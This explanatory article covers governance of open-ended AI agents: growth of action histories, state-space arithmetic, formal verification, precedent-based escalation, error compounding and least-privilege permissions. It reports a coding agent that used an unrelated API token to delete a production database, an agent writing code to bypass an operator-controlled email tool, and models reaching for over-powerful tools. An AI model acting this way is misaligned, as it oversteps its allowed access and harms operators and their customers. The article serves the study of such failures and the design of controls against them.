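# Governing AI agents with unbounded state spaces

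## What an open-ended agent is and how its history grows

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying a database, running code, searching the web or sending an email, and a surrounding program carries them out. In an open-ended agent, the model chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones, and the work ends when the model chooses no further action. Some other agents instead follow a script with a fixed number of steps.

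Governing an agent means getting useful work out of it while keeping data leaks, legal breaches and other harmful violations within limits its operator accepts. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that organisations have long pursued this aim with access permissions and systems that guard against data loss. Those methods work best when someone can describe in advance what the software will do, which nobody can do for an open-ended agent. The agent's state is everything that can affect what happens next, including the text the model is given, the notes the agent has stored and the condition of every system it can touch. Its state space, the set of states it may reach, is unbounded in the sense that it either has no limit fixed in advance or is too large to list or test.

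### From a single call to a loop

The simplest way to use a language model is to call it once. A person or a program sends a request, the model returns a text, and nothing else happens until somebody uses that text. An analyst who wants a paragraph on quarterly sales pastes the figures into the request, reads the result and decides whether to pass it on. Even a single call could return any of an astronomically large number of texts, so its output is hard to predict. But a person or a filter can inspect the whole output at one point, before it has any effect.

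*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the program executes the call, adds the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one user message. By the time the final message arrives, the agent has often already produced its main output by writing or changing code on the user's machine.

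Kaptein and colleagues use the example of an agent that somebody asks to "prepare a quarterly report". One run, meaning one execution of the task from start to end, might go like this:

1. The agent queries the customer database and gets back a table of the quarter's new and lost accounts, with names and contract values.
2. It reads the quarter's revenue and costs from the financial records.
3. Revenue is lower than the contracts imply, so the model requests a further query, this time for refunds.
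4. It searches the web for a competitor's published results.
5. It opens one of the pages that the search returned.
6. It writes and runs a short script that computes growth rates and draws two charts.
7. It saves the finished report in a shared folder.
8. It emails the report to a distribution list in its notes from last quarter, which includes an outside accountant.

The model then returns a message that the report has been sent, and the loop stops. The ordered record of these model calls, tool calls and results is the agent's action history. Kaptein and colleagues call it the execution path, and others call it a trace or trajectory.

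Nobody planned step 3, and on another run the refunds might never come up or the web search might come first. By step 8, the model is writing an email, and its input includes customer names, internal accounts and a stranger's web page. Kaptein and colleagues observe that a database read and an email are each harmless alone, but an external email sent after the read may leak data, which inspecting either step separately would not reveal.

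### Where the state sits

Part of the agent's state is in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at one time. Codex sends the whole conversation with every request and does not rely on the model's server to store it, so that text must contain everything the model can use from earlier steps. The developer's program assembles the prompt, so the developer can also log it. The window's size is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

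Persistent memory is the second place, consisting of notes or files that the agent can read again in a later session (one continuous period of work). In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built a small agent with both kinds of memory. A buffer held every message of the current run and started empty on the next, while a file that the agent could write to survived from run to run. They also let the agent set its own tasks, which is a stricter sense of "open-ended" than the usual one. Sometimes the agent failed to record that it had finished a task, and then set itself the same task again. When a user told it to prefer more novel tasks, it adjusted on the next run, but it had not stored the advice and the effect soon disappeared. The model was small and the observations were qualitative, so they don't indicate how often current agents lapse in this way. They do show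 that two runs with the same request and the same tools can diverge because of a line that an earlier run did or did not write.

The rest of the state lies in outside systems. In the example, these are the customer database, the financial records, the shared folder, the mail server and the public web. A developer can list the tools that reach these systems but cannot feasibly list every condition in which the agent may find them. A table of 1,000 customers with a single yes-or-no field has 2^1000 possible contents, a number with 302 digits, and the sales staff edit the real table every day. The owner of the competitor's website can rewrite it between runs, and whatever the page contains will enter the context window at step 5.

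Many agents get tools from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to data and software. Bolin notes that such a server can change the tools it offers during a conversation. The sandbox that restricts Codex's own command-line tool does not cover MCP tools, so those servers have to enforce their own limits.

The effects of an agent's actions also remain in outside systems. Clearing the context window and deleting the memory file would erase the agent's own record of the quarterly run, but the report would still be in the folder and in the accountant's inbox.

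### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose that the quarterly-report agent takes ten steps and can use any of 20 tools at each step. The number of possible tool sequences is 20^10, or about 10^13. A test bench that ran a thousand of them every second would need more than 300 years. The number of distinct runs is far greater, because each database query can take countless forms and each email can go to any address with any text. A competent model would never attempt most of these sequences, so the figure is a poor guide to what the agent is likely to do. It does rule out checking the possibilities one by one, but it doesn't settle what can be proved about such a system by other means.

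Ten steps is also a short run. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% limited their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths ranging from a few steps to thousands. At 200 steps, the same 20 tools give about 10^260 sequences.

The text grows more slowly than the number of possibilities, but somebody has to pay for the text and read it. If each step adds 2,000 tokens of calls and results, the history holds 400,000 tokens after 200 steps. The model processes the whole history again at every step, so it processes 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 400,000 at the last. For n steps of s tokens each, the total is s × n(n + 1)/2, or about 40 million tokens here. Doubling the run to 400 steps doubles the history to 800,000 tokens and roughly quadruples the processing,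 to 160 million.

TecAdmin lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, so the 200-step run would cost about $320 for input alone. Prompt caching removes most of that cost. The provider stores the computation for text the model has already processed and reuses it whenever a new prompt begins with exactly the same text. Prompts in an agent loop nearly always do, since each is the previous one with something added at the end. According to Bolin, cache hits make the work of running the model grow in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square, although the data that Codex sends over the network still grows with the square. *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026) puts the saving at up to 90% of input costs. Fable's discount is larger, with cache hits priced at $0.20 per million tokens. The 400,000 new tokens then cost $3.20 and the rereading about $8, for a total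 input cost of about $11. The cost of rereading still grows with the square of the number of steps, and beyond about 80 steps it exceeds the cost of the new text.

Caching makes it more expensive to change an agent's tools during a run. The cache fails if anything early in the prompt changes, and the tool descriptions sit near the beginning. If an operator withdraws a tool at step 200, the model has to process the whole history again. That costs about $3 in this example, which is trivial for one run but adds up over thousands. When permissions change during a conversation, Codex avoids this cost by adding a new notice at the end and leaving the old one in place, so the model has both versions in its context.

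The other device is the context summary, often called compaction. When the history passes some threshold, the program replaces it with a shorter version and the agent continues from there. If the threshold is 100,000 tokens and the summary takes 20,000, the 200-step run processes about 12 million tokens instead of 40 million, counting the calls that write the summaries. Each further step then adds about the same amount however long the run becomes, and even a small context window doesn't limit the run's length. But the summary loses detail, sometimes including the rules that the agent is supposed to follow. In Codex, compaction now happens automatically, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation in a form users cannot read.

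Neither device shortens the record of what the agent did. A person reviewing all 200 steps would have to read about 300,000 words, which takes about 20 hours of steady reading, and caching would not reduce the time needed to reread them.

### How agents differ from fixed software

Ordinary programs also meet inputs that nobody foresaw and vary in how long they run, but a reviewer can read the code to see under which condition the program sends an email. An agent's code does not contain that condition, because a language model decides when to send the email. Kaptein and colleagues list five properties that follow from leaving such choices to a language model. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and the evidence for the properties is uneven.

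The same agent may behave differently each time it attempts the same task. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives each agent six independent attempts at every task in its test suite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the results for an agent built on GPT-5, a model from 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On the tasks with mixed results, one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. METR also scored only whether the agent finished each task, not how it did so.

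The model also chooses tools and their arguments during the task, and the number of steps depends on those choices. Conventional workflow software calls a fixed series of services, so an auditor can approve the series once. An auditor can approve the quarterly-report agent's list of tools in advance, but cannot know the order or number of calls until the run ends.

Even a fixed list of tools limits an agent less if the agent can write its own code. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes a helper function to send email directly, bypassing the email tool that its operator controls. If the machine that runs the script in step 6 has network access, the agent in effect has far more than 20 tools. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues regarded this as an emerging concern because most enterprise agents could not run code without constraint. Coding agents are different. Codex, for example,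 comes with a tool for running shell commands, which its sandbox and permission settings then restrict. New tools have also become easier to make. Stein found signs of help from AI coding agents in 6% of MCP servers newly published in January 2025 and 62% of those newly published in February 2026. These figures cover tools that developers released with an agent's help, not tools that an agent made for itself during a task.

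Finally, agents can delegate work to other agents. The quarterly-report agent might start a sub-agent to research competitors, and the sub-agent would have its own context and action history. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank whose rules separate advisory staff from traders. An advisory agent reads confidential data on a pending deal and then gives a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's answer may include related information, which the advisory agent now holds alongside the confidential data. Each agent has stayed within its permissions, and a reviewer who sees only one of the two histories will find nothing wrong.

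### How long the tasks are and what agents can change

METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, which it calls their time horizon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, a rate of eightfold growth per year. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which the same article covers, added tasks that would take people far longer and found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

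A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. The agent's horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but this does not mean that it worked for that long. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The horizon also does not measure the number of steps in a run or how long a coding agent works between human inputs, which is measured separately.

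The trend is more certain than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of ten hours could correspond to a true value anywhere from a little over four hours to 23. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly become harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, whereas outside that range difficulty rises steadily each time the length is multiplied. Early gains from a few minutes to half an hour were therefore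 easier than they looked. Long horizons were difficult to measure because there were too few hard tasks, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it then had.

The horizons also come from tasks whose answers a program can check. METR's November tests included work that depends on judgment, and the models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A quarterly report involves both kinds of work. A program can check whether the revenue adds up, but deciding whether the accountant should see the customer names takes judgment.

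In daily work in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which reports these figures, adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. The median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day, which gives some idea of how much agent activity one person may be supervising.

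Longer tasks matter more for governance if the agent can change things along the way. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and sorted them by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools modify something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. The share of action tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

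That figure is a share of downloads, which are only a proxy for use. Action tools make up 36% of the tools developers have published, so the rise reflects what people install more than what developers publish. Stein had download data for about a fifth of the servers, could not observe whether an agent ever called an installed tool, and counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Someone who installs a mail server only to read messages therefore also adds to the count for sending them. Software and IT tools account for 90% of server downloads, so the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The study also misses use of the private tools that companies build for themselves. These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but the counting method alone can't easily explain a shift this large, since it stayed the same throughout.

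Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that operate a browser or a whole computer. Their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%, and servers with some ability to act accounted for 94% of general-purpose server downloads. Stein considers such tools harder to govern than narrow ones. The use and risk of a tool that transfers cryptocurrency are obvious, but an operator who grants an agent a browser tool permits it both to fetch a competitor's results and to download malware.

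## Estimating what an agent could do before it is deployed

Nobody can test every possible run of an agent, but an organisation can still learn a good deal about the agent before deploying it. Engineers can sometimes prove that a design rules out a certain action. Where they can't, records of similar work can suggest how often the agent will face a decision with little precedent, and the reliability of single steps gives a rough idea of whether a long run will succeed.

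### Three kinds of memory

*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies agents by the memory the surrounding program lets them carry from one step to the next. It treats the language model as a source of unpredictable choices among the actions the program permits. A proof that some action is impossible therefore holds whatever the model chooses, even after the operator replaces the model with a newer one.

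Agents in the simplest class have bounded memory. The program has a fixed set of states, and earlier steps can influence later ones only through the current state. A version of the quarterly-report agent built this way might have seven states: fetch customer figures, fetch financial figures, check the totals, draft, wait for approval, send, and finished. It stores the figures in a few slots of fixed size and can keep no other notes. The set of action histories that such an agent can produce is regular, which means that a machine with a fixed number of states can read any history once, in order, and determine whether the agent could have produced it.

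For these agents, an algorithm can determine whether the agent can ever reach a given state. It starts at the first state, follows every permitted move and marks each state it reaches, until it finds no new ones. If every path to "send" passes through "wait for approval", the agent cannot send an unapproved report. Given the probability of each move, an algorithm can also calculate the probability of reaching a bad state. Suppose that after checking the totals, the agent goes on to a draft and approval 90% of the time, goes back for more figures 9% of the time and, because of a design flaw, sends the report unapproved 1% of the time. The probability p of an unapproved report satisfies p = 0.01 + 0.09p, so p is about 1.1%, even though the agent can go back any number of times. If nobody knows how likely some tool result is, the algorithm can calculate the worst case instead.

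An agent in the second class also has a stack, a form of memory in which only the most recently added item is accessible. The report agent might start a subtask to explain low revenue, which starts another to check refunds, which starts a third for refunds in one region. Subtasks can be nested to any depth, but each must finish and return its result before the one that started it can continue. The possible histories are then context-free, meaning that they can be described by the same kind of grammar as text in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. Algorithms can still determine whether the agent can reach an unsafe condition, such as starting an email while a customer-data subtask is open, and how likely that is. However, no algorithm can determine, for every pair of such designs, whether both permit exactly the same histories, so an engineer who revises a design may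 have no general way to confirm that its behaviour is unchanged.

Agents in the third class have unbounded memory that they can read and write in any order. The report agent belongs here if it can add to its notes file without limit and reread any part of it. Given enough time, such an agent can carry out any computation that a computer can. Its possible histories are recursively enumerable, meaning that a program could eventually list every one of them. However, no program can always confirm that a given history will never appear on the list. A search can therefore prove that an unsafe history is possible by finding one, but it cannot rule one out just by running for a long time without finding any.

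The halting problem, which goes back to work Alan Turing published in 1937, limits what anyone can predict from an agent's design. Suppose a checker could take any agent's design and determine whether the agent will ever email customer names. An engineer could then build an agent that runs the checker on its own design and emails the names only if the result is "never". Either result would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. This rules out a checker that works for all agents, but engineers can still prove things about particular agents. For example, an agent with no email tool and no other outward connection cannot email anybody, however large its memory, which is one reason to limit permissions.

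These classes describe what the program enforces, which can easily be less than the diagram suggests. Koohestani and colleagues warn that the context window is also memory. If the seven-state agent sends the model the whole conversation at every step, the model can act on a customer's name or a sentence from a web page that none of the seven states records. Combining agents can have a similar effect. Three separate seven-state agents have at most 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 joint states, not counting the record of whose turn it is, and remain in the first class. If they share a notes file with no size limit, the group moves to the third class.

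### Finite computers and smaller models

In principle, every real agent belongs to the first class, because every real computer has finite memory. A deterministic machine with finite memory must eventually stop or return to a configuration it has already been in, and a checker could follow it until then.

There are too many possible configurations for a checker to examine in practice. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of one million, the window alone has 10^5,000,000 possible contents. Cutting the window to 1,000 tokens still leaves 10^5,000. The checker would also need to include the outside systems, which other people keep changing while the agent runs. Treating a web page as an unknown input and assuming the worst about it rules out little for an unrestricted agent, because the worst case is nearly anything its tools allow. If a server adds a tool during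 the run, the analysis is out of date.

Koohestani and colleagues therefore suggest either limiting the run, for example in steps or storage, or checking a simplified model that merges many real states into one. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, checked a simplified model of the control layer of an agent runtime. Each tool in that runtime acts only when it receives a single-use token, which the control layer issues after approving that specific action. The model has 291 reachable states. A program visited all of them and found none in which an action went ahead without a token. To show that the program could detect a fault, Soni also ran it on a version with a deliberate bypass of the control layer, and it found a four-step example of the bypass.

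Soni states explicitly that this proof is about a small model. It does not cover runs beyond the model's bounds or the learned component that scores an action's risk. For the report agent, a similar proof could show that the agent never sends an email without approval, but not that the approval was sensible.

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) derived small models from recordings of agents at work. They reduced each message to a type of action, such as a search or an edit, and merged all points in the recordings that followed the same type. The models for twelve public datasets had between 7 and 43 states each. In every dataset, the model could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in held-out runs on average. The models also rejected at least 99.9% of real sequences that had been shuffled, so they don't simply accept everything.

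The state counts are small partly because the method always yields one state per type of action plus a starting state. An agent with 20 tools would have a little over 20 states, however varied its behaviour. The model would not distinguish an email to the outside accountant from one to a colleague. Since each state records only the latest action, the model also cannot represent whether the agent read the customer database five steps earlier. Recordings cover only what an agent has done, so they cannot establish what it is unable to do. Models like these are useful for describing normal behaviour, but a safety proof needs states that somebody has designed and enforced.

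### How much precedent the past provides

Without a proof, an organisation can ask how much of the planned work resembles work it has already done. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) examines this question using a public log of purchasing at a multinational company. The log covers 251,734 cases and 1,595,923 events, such as creating an order, recording a delivery or clearing an invoice. Half the cases have five events or fewer, and the longest has 990.

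Their simplest description of a case uses only its latest activity, which gives 42 states. A more detailed version adds the type of item, whether the invoice check depends on a goods receipt, a band for the amount of money, and whether a person or a software system acted. This gives 668 states. A decision is then a pair, consisting of a state and the action that followed it. Blind mass is the share of decisions with too few past examples:

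B(τ) = (decisions whose state–action pair occurs fewer than τ times in the log) ÷ (all decisions)

The threshold τ is a choice. If all 50 past examples of a decision went well, the true failure rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 examples that all went well, the upper limit is 0.3%.

With 668 states, blind mass was 0.0165 at a threshold of 50, 0.0462 at 200 and 0.1253 at 1,000. In their abstract, Pal and Bhattacharya attribute the rise from 0.0165 to 0.1253 to the more detailed states, but both values come from the 668-state version and differ only in threshold. With the threshold fixed at 1,000, blind mass is 0.0324 with 42 states, 0.0681 with 190 and 0.1253 with 668, so the extra detail roughly quadruples it. Counting states instead of decisions lowers the 668-state figure to 0.0460. A company may therefore have many examples of nearly every situation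 but few examples of some of the actions that followed.

Pal and Bhattacharya turn this into a rule for when an agent should pass a decision to a person:

escalate if N(s) < τ, or H(s) > h₀, or w(s) > w₀

N(s) is the number of times the state s occurs in the log. H(s) is the entropy of the next action, −Σ p(a|s) log₂ p(a|s), where p(a|s) is the share of past cases in which action a followed s. Entropy measures how uncertain the next action is. It is zero bits if the same action always follows and two bits if four actions are equally likely. Changes to an order's approval had the highest entropy of any activity, at 3.19 bits, equivalent to about nine equally likely actions. The risk score w(s) rises from 0 to 1 with the average amount of money involved. It ignores legal and other consequences, which Pal and Bhattacharya say a real deployment should include.

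With τ = 50, w₀ = 0.6 and an entropy limit of 2 bits, 72.2% of decisions could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6% of cases could do so from start to finish. Lowering the limit to 1.5 bits reduced these shares to 53.3% and 7.1%. Much of the drop came from a few states that many cases pass through. In the later test, the 33 states with entropy between 1.5 and 2 bits made up only 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases passed through at least one of them.

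The rule also determines what supervision costs. If an automatic decision costs c_A and one by a person costs c_H, the expected cost per case is:

C = c_A × E[T] + (c_H − c_A) × Σ D(s)G(s)

E[T] is the average number of decisions in a case, and D(s) is the average number of visits to state s. G(s) is 1 where the rule escalates and 0 elsewhere, so the sum is the average number of escalations. A second version of the formula adds a penalty λ for every wrong automatic decision.

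To test these measures, Pal and Bhattacharya applied statistics from the earliest 80% of cases to the remaining 50,347. Their agent was a simulation built from the log, not a language model. In each state it either escalated or took the action that had most often followed in past cases. An action counted as correct if it matched what happened next in the real case. A case counted as safely completed if every automatic decision was correct, assuming that people handled every escalated decision correctly.

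| Entropy limit | Step accuracy: predicted | Step accuracy: actual | Safe completion: predicted | Safe completion: actual | Escalations per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 72.1% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 3.02 |
| 2.0 bits | 67.5% | 63.7% | 40.4% | 49.6% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 65.4% | 61.5% | 35.4% | 45.2% | 1.90 |

The predictions for single steps were too optimistic by an average of 3.4 percentage points across all the limits tested, while those for whole cases were too pessimistic. At 2 bits, the agent got every decision right without escalating in only 16.1% of cases.

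Suppose, in the cost formula, that an automatic decision costs $0.10 and a person's decision costs $5. The held-out cases have about 5.5 decisions each, so supervision costs about $15.35 per case at a limit of 1.5 bits and $11.63 at 2 bits. But the 2-bit limit also produces about 0.4 more wrong decisions per case. It saves money only if a wrong decision costs less than about $9.50, and a misdirected payment could easily cost more.

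The test cannot show whether a language model would choose a better action than the most common past one or do something no employee ever did. Matching the log is also an imperfect standard, since a different action might have been just as good. The method also needs a lot of historical data. A company that prepares one report per quarter would take more than 12 years to collect 50 examples of a decision that comes up once in each report. It could pool records from similar reports or run the agent many times on copies of its systems, but those runs would be less informative the less the copies resembled the real systems.

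### How errors compound

An agent that rarely makes an error on any one step can still be unreliable over a long run. If it gets 99.9% of its steps right, and errors are independent and never repaired, its chance of completing n steps without an error is 0.999^n. That is 99% for 10 steps, 82% for 200 and 37% for 1,000. To have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, the agent could make no more than about one error in 9,500 steps on average.

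This calculation assumes independence, meaning that every step carries the same risk of failure, whatever the task and whatever came before. In practice, some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose that half of them carry no risk and the other half carry a risk of 0.2% per step. The average risk at the first step is still 0.1%, but 57% of 1,000-step runs succeed instead of 37%. METR's data show that failures do cluster in certain tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which an agent's runs of the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, when independence would predict about 60%. Clustering also helps explain why, in the purchasing test, multiplying the accuracies of single steps underestimated the accuracy for whole cases.

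It's harder to determine whether the risk changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk per minute of human working time could explain METR's early results, but called the evidence merely suggestive. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk falls as a task proceeds. Zhao shows that the curves behind this conclusion cannot support it. In the example above, the risk among surviving runs falls over time because the risky tasks drop out, even though the risk never falls within any task.

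Repeated runs of a task can help show whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works. If the risk is constant, two runs of a task both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. If the risk rises during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is less than twice as long. Zhao's median estimates for leading models were about 1.3 times as long in METR's older data and 1.4 times in the newer data, which points to a rising risk. But when Zhao kept only the tasks in the newer data for which METR had timed people directly, the result was no longer statistically clear for any of the ten leading models. The apparent rise could also mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Zhao found no clear sign of a falling risk in any model, so a team has little basis for assuming that an agent becomes safer after the first hundred steps.

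The other assumption, that agents never repair their errors, is too pessimistic, though *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to expect much from repair. It traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the larger of its two collections of runs, the error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of all the failed runs, something in the history, such as a search result that didn't fit the plan, contradicted the error before the end. In 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction. Agents did respond to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or plan behind it.

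The sample contains only failures, so it excludes every run in which an agent repaired its error and succeeded, and the study doesn't give a repair rate. In 11 of the failed runs, human reviewers had blamed an earlier step than Wang and colleagues did, and in most of these the agents had corrected the earlier error before a later one caused the failure. A language model traced the errors, however, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how often human annotators would agree with it. The repair rate matters because if the agent repairs half of its errors in time, the 37% becomes 61%, and if it repairs nine in ten, it becomes 90%. An agent can correct a wrong growth rate in a draft, but it can't take back customer names it has already sent to the accountant.

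The 37% figure therefore illustrates the risk of long tasks more than it predicts how any particular agent will perform. Running the whole task repeatedly gives a better forecast, if the team records what the agent did as well as whether it finished.

### Choosing between a workflow and an agent

Koohestani and colleagues recommend giving an agent the weakest kind of memory that is enough for its task. Their procedure is to check whether the agent needs to keep information that grows as it works and, if so, whether a stack would be enough. Many tasks don't need growing memory, and some don't need an agent at all.

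A fixed workflow suits a report that follows the same steps every quarter. A script can run the queries and calculate the growth rates, then call a language model once to write the text. An auditor can read the order of steps in advance, and each run costs about the same. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes the economic case for fixed workflows in routine, high-volume work such as billing and claims, where variation between runs is a fault. Its example is a customer-support agent that uses 10,000 reasoning tokens to decide whether to accept a $15 return, a decision that older software made for a fraction of a cent. The essay is a practitioner's opinion and contains no measurements, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute at scale. But a fixed workflow won't look into refunds when revenue is low unless somebody included that step beforehand.

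An agent with a small set of states can go back and make that query, and it is still possible to prove properties of its behavior. With few states, past examples also accumulate quickly in each one, which makes blind mass and escalation costs easier to estimate. But somebody has to design the states and keep all other information out of the model's context. Cases that fit none of the states have to go to a person, whose time and attention are limited.

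An open-ended agent makes sense when nobody knows the steps in advance, as in research or difficult debugging. The O'Reilly essay points out that $100 of tokens is cheap if it fixes a million-dollar bug. Such an agent might discover that revenue fell because of a billing error that no workflow would have checked for. However, no general method can prove what the agent will never do, much of its work will have little precedent, and its runs may be long enough for small error rates to matter.

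One system can combine these designs. Koohestani and colleagues propose a small controller that decides which tool calls go through, with a more powerful agent working behind it. For the quarterly report, an open-ended agent could investigate the revenue gap with read-only access to internal records and return a text of limited length. A fixed workflow would then place the text in the report, wait for approval and send the email. Engineers could prove that nothing is sent without approval, even if they knew almost nothing about how the investigation would go. But they could not prove that the text contains no customer names, so someone would have to check it or prevent the investigating agent from accessing the names.

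## Limiting the agent's tools, permissions and budgets

An operator who cannot predict what an agent will attempt can still restrict what it is able to do. The guiding principle is least privilege, which is much older than AI agents and means that every user or program gets only the access its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, applies it at five levels. An operator can restrict which tools the agent sees, whether it may use a tool at the current step, what inputs it may give the tool (such as a recipient or a file path), how much data the tool returns, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. The survey notes that the flexibility that makes agents useful also tempts developers to grant broad access at the start.

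### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway.

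The agent needed an API token to do this, which is a string of characters that a program presents to prove it has permission. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for deletions too. The agent sent one command, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in staging and production. The command deleted the production database, and the whole episode took nine seconds.

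The backups seemed to be lost too, because Railway stored them on the same volume. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, drivers arrived to collect cars that nobody could match to a reservation. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed on Monday that the lost data had been recovered.

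Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the token and the immediate deletion, but says that the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full authority. Abdelwahab disagrees, listing narrower tokens for a workspace, a project or a single environment, but concedes that the easiest way to get a token produced the broadest kind. Both have an interest in where the blame falls. The narrower tokens mostly restrict where a token works, though, and Crane also complained about what it could do there.

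A token limited to staging or to domain changes would have stopped the deletion. A token limited to production might not have, because the database was in production too. Isolating the agent from the file that held the token would have stopped it earlier, by keeping the agent from reading the token. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* faults PocketOS for keeping the token in its code. Blocking the agent's connection to Railway would also have worked, provided the staging task didn't need it. A cap on steps or spending would not have helped, because the deletion took a single nine-second call. Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours, which would have let Crane undo this one.

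### Why instructions and tool lists are not enough

Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. When asked to explain the deletion, the agent quoted a rule against destructive git commands (git manages versions of code) unless the user requests them. That rule did not literally cover the deletion, which was made through a call to a cloud provider. The agent also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such statements follow patterns in training data and the conversation, so they are weak evidence about the cause.

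Better wording in a prompt helps only up to a point. An instruction is text in the context window, alongside tool results and web pages. It makes some actions less likely, but the surrounding program still carries out whatever the model requests. If an instruction reduces forbidden emails to one in 1,000 runs, a company with 10,000 runs a year should still expect about ten a year. A limit is a check outside the model that can refuse the request. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent runtime built around this separation, in which the model proposes actions and the host application authorises them. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety, and such a check can only be as good as the permissions it enforces.

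Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how models choose tools when nothing restricts their choice, in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could complete it. Three of the tools had more power than the task needed, and the other three returned a temporary error at first. Six models each used a powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in only 53 tasks, but in 35 of these it had already seen two weaker tools fail. Instructing models to prefer the least powerful tool reduced this behavior, though less after failures. When one model was trained to refuse harmful requests, its harmfulness score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

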